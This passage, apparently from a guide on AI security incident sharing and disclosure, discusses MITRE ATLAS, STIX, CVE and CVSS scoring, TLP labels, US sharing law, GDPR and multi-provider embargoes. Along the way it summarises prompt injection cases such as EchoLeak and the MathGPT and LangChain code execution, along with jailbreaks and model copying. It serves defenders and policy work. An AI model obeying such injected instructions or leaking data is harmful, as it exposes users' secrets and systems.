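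His company, Preamble, sells AI security products. The paper does not test whether two analysts would label the same attack the same way, and he concedes that they will disagree about where one aim ends and the next begins. Senders can still use the components as a reminder of what to describe, even if they never fill in the formal record.

### MITRE ATLAS

Two companies may describe the same attack pattern in different words, which makes it hard to find related reports. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of standard names and identifiers for methods of attacking AI systems. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

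A tactic in ATLAS is something the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a way of achieving it, and a case study lists, in order, the techniques used in one documented attack. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's own testers attacked a model that approved requests for computing resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused. A defender can check whether its own logs would have recorded each of these steps.

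Most ATLAS tactics come from ATT&CK. The two specific to ATLAS are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy. A report on MathGPT would cite the identifiers of the ATLAS techniques for prompt injection, running commands, finding unprotected credentials and denying service. Another company could then search its past reports for the same identifiers.

A report should give the ATLAS release number along with the identifiers, because the catalogue has grown quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. The catalogue's *Updates* (2025) page listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. CyberDefenders counted 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies as of the May 2026 release. An organisation that checked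 its defences only against the September list would have missed roughly a third of the techniques in the May one.

Researchers or company testers carried out some of the attacks in the ATLAS case studies, including the Microsoft and MathGPT cases, so CyberDefenders' description of them as "real attacks on real systems" could mislead. ATLAS labels each technique by the strength of its evidence. "Feasible" means the technique worked in research, "demonstrated" means testers showed it on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker used it in an actual incident. A security team with limited time can start with the realized techniques.

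MITRE also runs a private exchange called AI Incident Sharing, which it launched in 2024 with more than 15 companies. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2024) lists Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and the financial sector's ISAC among its partners. Organisations submit incidents through a web form. Rigby reports in *MITRE Announces AI Incident-Sharing Project* that trusted contributors then receive protected and anonymised data about incidents in working AI systems. The form has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory. Longpre and colleagues found that it doesn't let reporters stay anonymous to MITRE itself.

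The exchange seems most useful to an organisation that wants to learn from attacks on others and can spare someone to complete a long form. It is less suited to the first hours of an attack. MITRE has since added a public product, the Rapid Response Report, which analyses a major AI security event soon after it happens. Before joining the private exchange, an organisation should ask how many incidents contributors have shared.

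### STIX and what it can't yet express

A large company may receive thousands of indicators a day, too many to copy by hand. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a standard format that lets security software read them. A companion standard, TAXII, is used to send them between organisations' systems.

A STIX report consists of linked objects, and the format can already describe the MathGPT case. One object would describe the vulnerability, a second the attack pattern (with its ATLAS identifier as a reference), and a third the mitigation. Links would record that the attack pattern targets the vulnerability and that the mitigation addresses it.

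A STIX indicator usually contains a pattern that software can match against recorded data to detect an attack. This works for addresses, fingerprints and fixed phrases, but not for "a request that makes the model write code to read secrets", which has no fixed wording. Standard STIX also has no dedicated fields for a model's version, the tools an agent could use or the share of attempts that succeeded. A sender can put these facts in the free-text description, but software can't reliably sort by them there.

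The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposes adding fields for threats such as prompt injection and model poisoning. STIX allows such extensions, but the recipient's software has to support them, so recipients will gain little if every security company writes its own extension. In August 2026 McHugh still listed a STIX extension for his components as future work. For now, a sensible sender puts addresses and fingerprints in STIX and attaches a written report for the rest.

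### Which AI flaws receive a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier lets everyone refer to the same flaw and lets adopters check whether they have installed the fix. Organisations authorised by the CVE programme, including many software makers, assign identifiers to weaknesses in particular products that someone can exploit to expose or alter information or make a system unavailable. Flaws in products that contain AI can qualify.

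EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, qualified for a CVE identifier, CVE-2025-32711. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would later retrieve the email and leak data from its current context. Flaws in the code around a model qualify too. LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, had a maths component that ran model-written code much as MathGPT did, and the flaw became CVE-2023-29374. Someone who had read about the MathGPT flaw as a general pattern could have looked for the same flaw in LangChain.

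Other problems generally fall outside the catalogue:

- A biased or false answer breaks no security boundary.
- A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text is a doubtful case, because the provider's policy has failed but no data or system may have suffered.
- Prompt injection in general is a type of weakness. It belongs in CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a separate list of weakness types.
- A model file that someone built as malware is an attack tool. Recipients need its fingerprint so that they can find and delete it.

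If three companies independently make the same design mistake, each product normally needs its own CVE identifier. An adopter that looks up one may never learn about the other two unless the reports also cite a common CWE entry or ATLAS technique. An AI flaw without a CVE identifier may still be serious, so a security team that sorts its work by CVE alone will miss some serious flaws.

### Severity scores

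Many organisations decide what to fix first with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how easily an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw, and on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS suits the LangChain flaw well, because an attacker could run any code over the internet without an account. The US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 9.8.

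CVSS works less well when an attack succeeds only sometimes. The assessor rates the attack's complexity as low or high and cannot enter a success rate such as 10%. McHugh recommends reporting a range of success rates alongside the attack. This seems better than including the uncertainty in the score, since an attacker who can easily retry may not mind failing nine times out of ten.

Assessors can also disagree about the boundaries of an AI system. Suppose an attacker can read confidential data over the internet without an account or any action by the victim. Under CVSS version 3.1, the flaw scores 7.5 if the damage stays within the vulnerable component and 8.6 if it reaches another. When an AI assistant leaks a user's mailbox, two careful assessors may disagree about whether the damage reached another component. Version 4.0 rates the damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately,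 but the assessor still has to decide where the vulnerable system ends.

The largest gap in CVSS is that its base score does not measure how dangerous a model's output is. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon scores zero if it does no damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Krawczyk and colleagues describe a taxonomy by Pispa and others that records where in a model's life a vulnerability arises, which qualities it affects (such as accuracy, privacy or safety), and how severe its impact is. The seven-level impact scale runs from normal functioning to an attacker directing the system to act beyond its limits. MathGPT would probably rank near the top. The scale measures how much control the attacker has, but not how many organisations run the same system.

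OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has drafted a scoring system for AI agents that combines CVSS with a rating of traits such as autonomy and use of tools. An early draft averaged the two, so a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 in a simple application with an agent rating of 2 would score 5.9 before any adjustment for current threats. That looks too low for an application like MathGPT, which had little autonomy but still ran an attacker's code.

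Krawczyk and colleagues conclude that there is no widely accepted standard for categorising AI weaknesses. A sender should therefore give a CVSS score where one makes sense and state the facts behind it. The recipient can then set its own priority based on the tools and data its system can reach.

### How much detail to include

The provider needs the full attack, including the exact text and settings, so its engineers can reproduce the problem and check the fix. Other adopters can usually protect themselves with the attack pattern, the signs to look for in logs and the mitigation. The sender can write a separate document for each audience and mark each document with a handling label showing who may see it.

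Large collections of attack text are often less useful than their size suggests. Krawczyk and colleagues cite the security company HiddenLayer's ratings of public prompt injection datasets. HiddenLayer advised against a set of 602,000 prompts because they were unlabelled and covered a narrow range of attacks, but recommended one with 3,750 examples. A defender given the larger set would have to work out what each prompt was for.

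If the sender withholds the text of an attack, the adopter can't try it and may not know whether its own system is exposed. A harmless test often solves this. For the MathGPT pattern, the sender could supply a request that makes a vulnerable application print an agreed word. This would show that a user can steer the code, but wouldn't reveal how to steal a key. If the word doesn't appear, the adopter should repeat the test several times before concluding that its system isn't exposed.

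A general pattern can also help copycats. McHugh points out that defenders can test for combinations of his components that haven't been seen yet. An attacker could use the same list for ideas. But a capable attacker can probably find a broad pattern without help, while many adopters won't check for it until someone tells them. The exact text mainly saves work for less skilled attackers, who can paste it in.

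When the provider can fix the flaw, the sender can hold back the full attack until users have the fix. But the UK's NCSC has argued that the risk of prompt injection may never disappear entirely, because current language models don't inherently distinguish instructions from data. When no complete fix is expected, the sender should normally release the pattern and the mitigations early and restrict the working text to people who need it for testing. If the pattern alone would let a novice cause serious harm and adopters have no way to protect themselves, the sender should share even the pattern only with the provider and a small group of responders until a mitigation exists.

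## Confidentiality, anonymity and legal protection for those who share

A handling label doesn't protect the sender from a lawsuit, and a recipient who ignores it has usually broken a promise but not the law. Before sending anything sensitive, an organisation has to decide who may see it and check which laws protect or restrict the disclosure.

### Traffic Light Protocol labels

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of colour labels that show how far a recipient may pass information on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version, which has four colours and a stricter form of amber.

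| Label | Who may see the information | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | A working prompt injection against an email assistant that has no fix yet, given to three named engineers at the provider |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Logs showing how an attacker made a bank's coding agent reveal its keys |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it | A warning that a security company can use to check its customers' AI agents |
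| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | An attack pattern and suggested log searches, sent to every member of a health ISAC |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to install a patch that the provider has released |

The difference between the two amber labels matters more than usual with AI providers, because a large provider may have millions of clients. A sender who gives such a provider a working attack should normally choose AMBER+STRICT.

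TLP limits how recipients share information, but not how they use it. A company that receives a jailbreak under TLP:RED could still train an unrelated product on it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted purposes limits such use among its members. Pasting a restricted report into an outside chatbot also shares it with the company that runs the chatbot, so organisations should decide in advance which AI tools their staff may use on labelled material.

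### The handling checklist

The JCDC playbook's checklist asks the sender to specify who may receive the report, whether CISA may name the source, and what feedback the sender wants. A hospital reporting an attack on its AI assistant might write:

> The full report is TLP:AMBER+STRICT. You may send the attached one-page summary to the health ISAC as TLP:GREEN. Do not name us or our region. Please tell us by Friday whether another hospital has seen the same hidden instructions, and ask us before any wider release.

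The separate summary saves time because CISA can warn others without going back to the hospital for permission. The specific question also helps because it gives a busy analyst something to look up, unlike "any feedback welcome". The hospital should add a contact who can answer questions outside office hours.

A report sent to CISA may be shared with other agencies. The U.S. Code requires the government to pass indicators it receives under the main US sharing law to seven departments and offices, including Defense, Justice and Commerce. The government must do this automatically for reports that arrive through the real-time system, and as quickly as practicable for others. Anyone who wants only one or two officials to see a report should ask CISA how it will treat the label before sending the report.

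### Passing on a report without naming its source

An intermediary such as an ISAC can issue a warning under its own name instead of the victim's. The victim sends the full report to an analyst, who removes the victim's name, rewrites the account as an attack pattern and returns the draft for the victim's approval. The ISAC then publishes it and relays any questions to the victim. This works better than an anonymous email to the whole membership, because the analyst can confirm that the sender is genuine and recipients can still ask for details.

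Removing the victim's name often isn't enough to hide its identity. Logs contain internal computer names and account numbers, screenshots show company logos, and documents record who wrote them. The attack text may mention the target, for example by telling the assistant to search for a particular executive's messages. Other details identify the victim only in combination. If only eight of an ISAC's 200 members use the affected product, and only two of those operate in the region mentioned in the warning, a reader has an even chance of guessing the victim. A news story about an outage at one of the two on the date of the attack would identify it.

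To make the source harder to identify, the analyst can remove the region, give a month instead of a date, and combine several cases in one warning. Describing the attack as a general pattern also helps, because "an application that runs model-written code" could refer to many more companies than "an application that answers maths questions".

Staying anonymous to the provider is much harder, because the provider needs the exact prompt to reproduce the flaw and can search its records for that prompt to find the customer's account. Most adopters should therefore identify themselves to the provider under a confidentiality agreement and stay anonymous to everyone else. The intermediary will still know the adopter's name, and a court could order the intermediary to disclose it.

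### What the US sharing law covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, but separate from the agency CISA) protects companies that share certain security information with one another or with the government. The U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions* (2024) defines the two kinds of material the Act protects.

A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat or weakness. The term covers more than the technical traces that security teams usually call indicators, and includes security vulnerabilities, methods of defeating a security control, the harm an incident caused, and ways of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in. A defensive measure is something applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The term excludes measures that damage or break into someone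 else's system without consent.

Both definitions depend on the term "cybersecurity threat", which means an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The law's definition excludes actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service or licence.

Congress wrote these definitions before companies sold chatbots and AI agents. The answers below follow from the wording, and a court could decide the doubtful cases differently.

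| AI material | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious prompt that makes an agent reveal secret keys | Almost certainly | It is a method of defeating a security control |
| A filter that detects the prompt | Almost certainly | It is a defensive measure |
| A weakness in an agent that nobody has attacked | Yes, if it could help someone defeat a security control | Vulnerabilities count without an attack |
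| A user's conversation log | In part | Only the passages needed to describe the threat count |
| A jailbreak that makes a model write break-in tools | Probably | The output may lead to an attack on another system |
| A jailbreak that only produces offensive text | Probably not | No system or data suffers, and the user may only have broken consumer terms |
| An agent that deletes files by mistake | Usually not | There is no unauthorised effort, though the failure may reveal a vulnerability |
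| A test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon | Probably not | The danger is to people rather than to a computer system |

An agent that breaks into another company's system without anyone telling it to is a harder case than the accidental deletion. It can reasonably be argued that the incident qualifies, because the definition refers to an action and doesn't require a human attacker. But "unauthorised effort" could also be read as implying someone who intends the harm. A company reporting the incident can avoid most of this uncertainty by describing the weakness that let the agent in, because a vulnerability qualifies by itself.

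It is also unclear whether legal protection covers sharing information about distillation attacks, in which an outsider sends a model many questions and trains a copy on the answers. The attacker may use ordinary paid accounts, so it is debatable whether the model's confidentiality has suffered or the customer has merely broken the terms of service. The case for protection is stronger if the accounts were stolen. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs. But he would like Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation.

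Until Congress does so, a sender can put the clearly protected material in one document and discuss wider safety concerns in another. Otherwise a company may believe the law protects a whole report when it protects only part of it.

### Protections and their conditions

The law's main protection is against lawsuits. According to the U.S. Code, courts must promptly dismiss a case against a private organisation for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure in line with the law. Before sharing, the organisation must remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to a threat.

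To be protected from lawsuits when reporting to the federal government, the sender must also generally use the Department of Homeland Security's reporting process, which accepts email, a web form or an automated connection. The exceptions are follow-up conversations about an indicator the sender has already shared, and a regulated company telling its own federal regulator about a threat. A provider that sends its first report to a contact at the NSA may therefore lack this protection unless it also sends the report through the department's process.

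Material that companies share with the federal government under the law has several other protections:

- Sending it doesn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. The sender can also mark it as proprietary.
- Officials must withhold it from people who make public-records requests, at both federal and state level.
- Agencies may not use it to regulate the sender's lawful activities or bring an enforcement action over them. They may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules.

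The privilege protection covers what a company shares with the federal government, but not what it shares with competitors. A company that gives competitors its lawyers' analysis of an incident could lose the right to keep that analysis out of court, so it should send them only the technical facts.

The limit on regulatory use does not stop an agency from investigating unlawful conduct, and the law leaves separate duties to report incidents in place. Federal officials may also use what they receive to prosecute computer fraud, espionage or theft of trade secrets. If a provider includes a customer's account details, those details could reach a prosecutor.

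The sharing law also doesn't override contracts, such as an adopter's promise to a provider not to disclose test results. Adopters that expect to share findings should negotiate an exception for security reports when they buy the product. The law also doesn't give outside researchers permission to test other people's systems.

### Lapses since September 2025

CISA 2015, the US law on sharing cyber threat information, expired on 30 September 2025 at the end of its original ten-year term. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, and it then lapsed again for several days (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A second renewal lasted until 30 September 2026. A stopgap measure now keeps the law's protections in place until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing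 law through defense authorization* (2026). *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) still gave that expiry date on 23 November.

Material that companies shared while the law was in force stays protected after the law expires. Sharing while the law has lapsed is riskier, and a company that shared anything in October 2025 or the first days of February 2026 should ask a lawyer whether the later renewals cover it.

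The lapses have probably done more to discourage newcomers than to stop established exchanges. According to Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025), companies kept sharing during the first lapse but had to reassess their legal risks. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" among existing participants, though the uncertainty may have deterred organisations from starting or expanding. This matters for AI because many of the exchanges that adopters need don't exist yet.

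A longer renewal has support in both parties. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the law through 2035, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, refuses to support a long extension without provisions that stop the government from pressing companies to restrict speech. He and Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, have discussed Paul's amendment several times without agreeing. Thirty-five business associations wrote to Congress in November to support the House extension.

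The House text would also add a definition of AI and update the government's sharing procedures, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A definition of AI wouldn't by itself settle whether a jailbreak or a distillation attack counts as a threat. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the current law, so companies keep their protection while Congress decides what to change.

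Organisations should build an arrangement that will still work if the law lapses on 11 December. Members can sign a contract that covers confidentiality, permitted uses and legal claims between them, and decide now what they will still send if the law lapses. Patterns and fixes that contain no personal or commercial information carry little legal risk whether or not the law is in force.

### Private meetings after CIPAC

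Companies also discuss threats with officials in meetings, where much of what they say is neither an indicator nor a defensive measure. A provider might admit that its monitoring misses a certain kind of misuse, or a power company might explain which systems it could not run without AI. From 2006, companies could have these conversations in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Federal law normally requires government advisory groups to meet in public and open their records, but the Department of Homeland Security exempted CIPAC.

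The department ended CIPAC in March 2025, and the ANCHOR-CI councils replaced it in July 2026. Between those dates, companies lacked the established legal basis for private group meetings with the government. The change also left a dispute over liability, because CIPAC's exemption had only kept discussions out of public view. That made it harder for a plaintiff or journalist to learn of them, but it didn't stop anyone from suing.

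The department can already exempt a new council from the open-meeting rules, but only Congress can bar private lawsuits. Companies that take part in ANCHOR-CI will therefore depend on the 2015 law for protection from lawsuits, and that law covers only part of what they discuss. Before speaking freely, participants should get written answers on whether the meeting is exempt, who keeps the notes and whether regulators will attend. They can then send any technical details separately through the department's reporting process.

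### Competition law

Under the sharing law, private organisations, including rivals, don't violate US antitrust law when they exchange indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another prevent, investigate or reduce a threat. OpenAI could therefore send Google a prompt injection and help its engineers reproduce it.

The exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. If two providers find that the same attack works on both their models, they may compare fixes, but an agreement to delay their next releases would concern competition rather than security. A written agenda and a lawyer in the room make it easier to keep the two subjects separate.

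Sharing between rivals would not automatically become illegal if the law lapsed. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. EU law has no identical exemption, but it also mainly targets agreements and exchanges of commercial information that reduce competition, and sharing a technical description of an attack rarely has that effect.

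In September 2026, AI companies disagreed about whether they needed a broader antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. OpenAI had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called on the industry to slow development of the most powerful models, suggested that the government consider an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought they didn't need one. Lawyers had warned that coordination among the leading laboratories could count as an unlawful restriction of output.

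Much of the disagreement depends on what the companies plan to do together, and Lehane gave no details. He is probably right if they want to exchange attack patterns, fixes and most security test results, since the law already allows this. Amodei has the better case if they want to agree on how fast to develop or release models. Such an agreement limits what customers can buy, and a court may find it illegal even if the companies meant well.

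Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, objects that calls for stricter safety could help the leading laboratories stay ahead by letting them set rules for everyone else. His objection is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow. Congress could limit it to named safety risks, exclude general agreements among the market leaders, and require the companies to share the results with smaller developers.

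### Users' data

Conversation logs are among the most useful evidence of an attack, but they can contain medical questions, company secrets and other people's messages. If an attacker makes an assistant search a stolen mailbox, most of the personal information in the log belongs to the victim. A log of 300 messages may contain only four that show how the attack worked. The provider should replace the names and addresses in those four before sharing them, and keep the full log in case investigators need it.

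In the US, the 2015 law lets companies share qualifying indicators even where other federal or state laws would restrict disclosure. This matters to providers because the Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that offer communication services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. It is unclear how far that Act applies to chatbot conversations. It has exceptions, for example to protect the provider's own rights or property, and providers would have to rely on these if the 2015 law lapsed. Material that isn't an indicator, such as the unrelated parts of a log, has no special protection even now. A provider that shares such material in breach of its own privacy policy could also face action by the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving customers.

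The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter about what counts as personal data. An account name or internet address can qualify if someone can link it to a person. A company that replaces names with codes but keeps the key still holds personal data. An organisation needs a legal basis to share personal data and must share only what the purpose requires.

Under the GDPR, protecting networks and information can be a legitimate interest that gives an organisation a legal basis for processing personal data, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Sending other providers the address an attack came from would often meet this test, but sending the user's whole conversation history usually wouldn't. Health information and other sensitive data need a further legal basis, so the sender should remove them unless the report makes no sense without them.

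A European adopter that reports to an American body must also follow the GDPR's rules on sending personal data outside the EU. Those rules may require approved contract terms or a recipient certified under the EU–US data agreement. The American sharing law doesn't protect the adopter from a European regulator. The simplest solution is often to send the full evidence to the provider under the existing contract and give everyone else an attack pattern that contains no personal data.

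## Disclosing a flaw that affects several AI providers

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes it after a fix or an agreed date. If only one provider is affected, the finder and that provider can agree on the date. A flaw that affects several providers requires a common plan, because one company's announcement can expose the customers of the others.

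The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of flaws in ordinary software since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) adopts, covers "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy. A model's behaviour can therefore qualify even if all the code works as its programmers intended. Deciding how to respond is harder. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* acknowledges that it isn't always clear what "fixing" means for an AI system.

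### Confirming the flaw and finding everyone affected

The finder of a flaw in a model has to repeat the attack and record how often it works, whereas with ordinary software they trigger the flaw on the current version and then look for other products that contain the same code. The finder can use invented data to test the model. For example, getting an assistant to leak a dummy file is enough to show that it leaks files.

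The finder should also check whether the technique gives an attacker anything new. After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, the company tried the same tasks on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in the jailbreak report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that the jailbreak was minor, but it was reasonable to make the comparison. A finder who has already made the same comparison will spend less time arguing with the provider.

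No list of shared components shows which models have the same behavioural weakness, so someone has to try the attack pattern on each model. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads Carnegie Mellon University's AI Security Incident Response Team, says in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who report a flaw usually don't look across other vendors. A finder with limited time should at least test an attack on many other models when it beats a well-defended one, because such attacks transferred most often in the competition described earlier.

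### Choosing a coordinator

A finder dealing with one or two responsive providers can often handle disclosure alone. CERT/CC becomes useful when more providers are affected, when one doesn't answer, or when the finder wants to stay anonymous. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, and CERT/CC's is one of only three that allow anonymity.

CERT/CC takes reports through an online platform called VINCE. Its staff and the AI Security Incident Response Team review the reports, look for other affected companies and arrange disclosure where they think it is warranted. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes. CERT/CC can't force a company to fix a flaw, but it can publish the flaw if the company does nothing.

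Many AI companies will be new to coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC compares the reaction of first-time vendors to the stages of grief, from denial and anger to acceptance, so a company whose first reply is hostile may still cooperate later. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a separate Disclosure Coordination Center for AI, which would pass standard reports to everyone affected along the supply chain. CERT/CC is currently the closest equivalent.

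### Setting the embargo

An embargo is the agreed period in which those told of a flaw keep it confidential. CERT/CC's policy is to publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, though it may move the date if the flaw is unusually serious or attackers are already using it.

A long embargo gives the slowest company time to act, but it leaves adopters exposed without their knowledge, and someone else may find the flaw in the meantime. Every extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with ten recipients and 45% with thirty.

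An embargo that lasts until a flaw in a model's behaviour is fixed may never end. It is better to agree on a date by which each provider can add a filter, restrict a tool or warn its customers, even if the underlying weakness remains.

The disclosure date should also depend on severity. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale for jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) lists its four measures: how much capability the attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily the attacker can turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. Discoverability matters most for the embargo, because secrecy gives providers little time if others are likely to find the flaw within days.

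CERT/CC's Vultron protocol, a formal model of disclosure among many parties, helps them decide when to end an embargo. It tracks whether the provider knows of the flaw, whether a fix is ready, whether users have the fix, whether the public knows of the flaw, whether a working exploit is public and whether attacks have begun. The embargo should generally end once any of the last three happens.

### Testing fixes and publishing

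A software patch usually removes the faulty code, but fixes to AI products vary more. The law firm Burges Salmon describes two examples from OpenAI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control a session and impersonate the user, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded with product changes, policy enforcement and further training of its classifiers (models that detect and block dangerous requests).

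Changes like these may reduce an attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent tries after the change, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 300 failures put it below about 1%. But an attacker who can try 100 times against a model with a 1% rate still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers should also test reworded versions of the attack and count how many harmless requests the provider now blocks.

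Some products will get the fix late. CERT/CC warns that an AI system can be hard to update if it depends on a particular version of another company's model.

The public notice for a software flaw normally names the repaired version. If a flaw in an AI model has no complete fix, the notice should say plainly that the weakness remains. It should list the models and dates tested, the attack's success rates before and after the change, and the temporary protections. It should also give a retest date, since a later update can bring the behaviour back.

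### What 264 AI vendors accept

These steps assume that providers accept the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle vulnerability reports. They took the companies from nine AI product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, and found 168 policies by searching company websites, bounty platforms and the web. For the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws, they also traced changes up to August 2025. Two researchers independently classified 100 of the 422 passages about AI and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

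| Approach | Vendors | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Nine encourage AI reports and explain what they want; 29 add AI products or flaws to their ordinary policy; eight send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | They have a reporting channel, but their own policies don't address AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no reporting channel that the researchers could find; seven refuse AI reports |

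The nine most active supporters included Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and GitHub were among the eight with a separate channel. The label "restrictive" is a little misleading, because most vendors in that group had no public way to report any flaw, AI-related or not.

Whether vendors accept a report depends heavily on the type of flaw. Their policies put prompt injection in scope ten times and out of scope four times. They put model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by querying it, in scope nine times and out of scope once. Jailbreaks were in scope only three times and out of scope eight times. These numbers are small, but the pattern makes commercial sense because vendors mostly accept flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data.

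Google told researchers that abuse risks are often inherent to product features, a phrase the study uses in its title. For example, a model that can write persuasive letters can also write persuasive scams, and this ability can't be traced to a single line of code. Google also said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that model safety issues aren't separate bugs it can fix directly. Other vendors excluded reports because the model was behaving as expected or because they saw no measurable security impact.

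The argument about the user's own session works for offensive text that nobody else sees, but not for output that helps someone attack a third party. Because a complete fix is difficult, a provider has good reason not to promise a patch, but it can still use the report to improve its filters. Google's practice is better than the phrase suggests, because the company used those words to explain why it has a dedicated channel for abuse risks.

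The study covers only public policies, and a company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor's policy didn't mention them, for example, but the company had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Piao and colleagues also point out that a finder may not know which company's model an application uses. They recommend that application makers either forward reports to the model's provider or name the provider so that the finder can report the flaw directly.

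### Bug bounties and their confidentiality terms

In the study, 40% of vendors had a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Of the 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

Providers have since begun to accept more kinds of reports. According to Cyber Security News' *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty to Detect AI-Specific Vulnerabilities*, OpenAI's public safety programme accepts reports of serious abuse risks that don't count as conventional vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for jailbreaks of its safety classifiers, and the amount depends on how detailed and accurate the model's forbidden answers are.

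Bounty terms can make it hard to report a flaw to every provider it affects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and neither agreement clearly allows the finder to tell another affected provider. This amounts to an embargo with no end date. A finder who suspects that a flaw affects several providers should read the terms before submitting anything, and get written permission to notify the other providers and a coordinator.

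Anthropic offers less restrictive terms for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing such an agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because of government pressure, and they want the same terms for other dangerous subjects.

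The UK's NCSC and AI Security Institute support bounties for reports of safeguard bypasses. A bounty mostly produces a backlog if the company lacks the people and procedures to handle the reports, and the two bodies advise having these in place first, according to Professional Security's summary.

### Reports that don't lead to a fix

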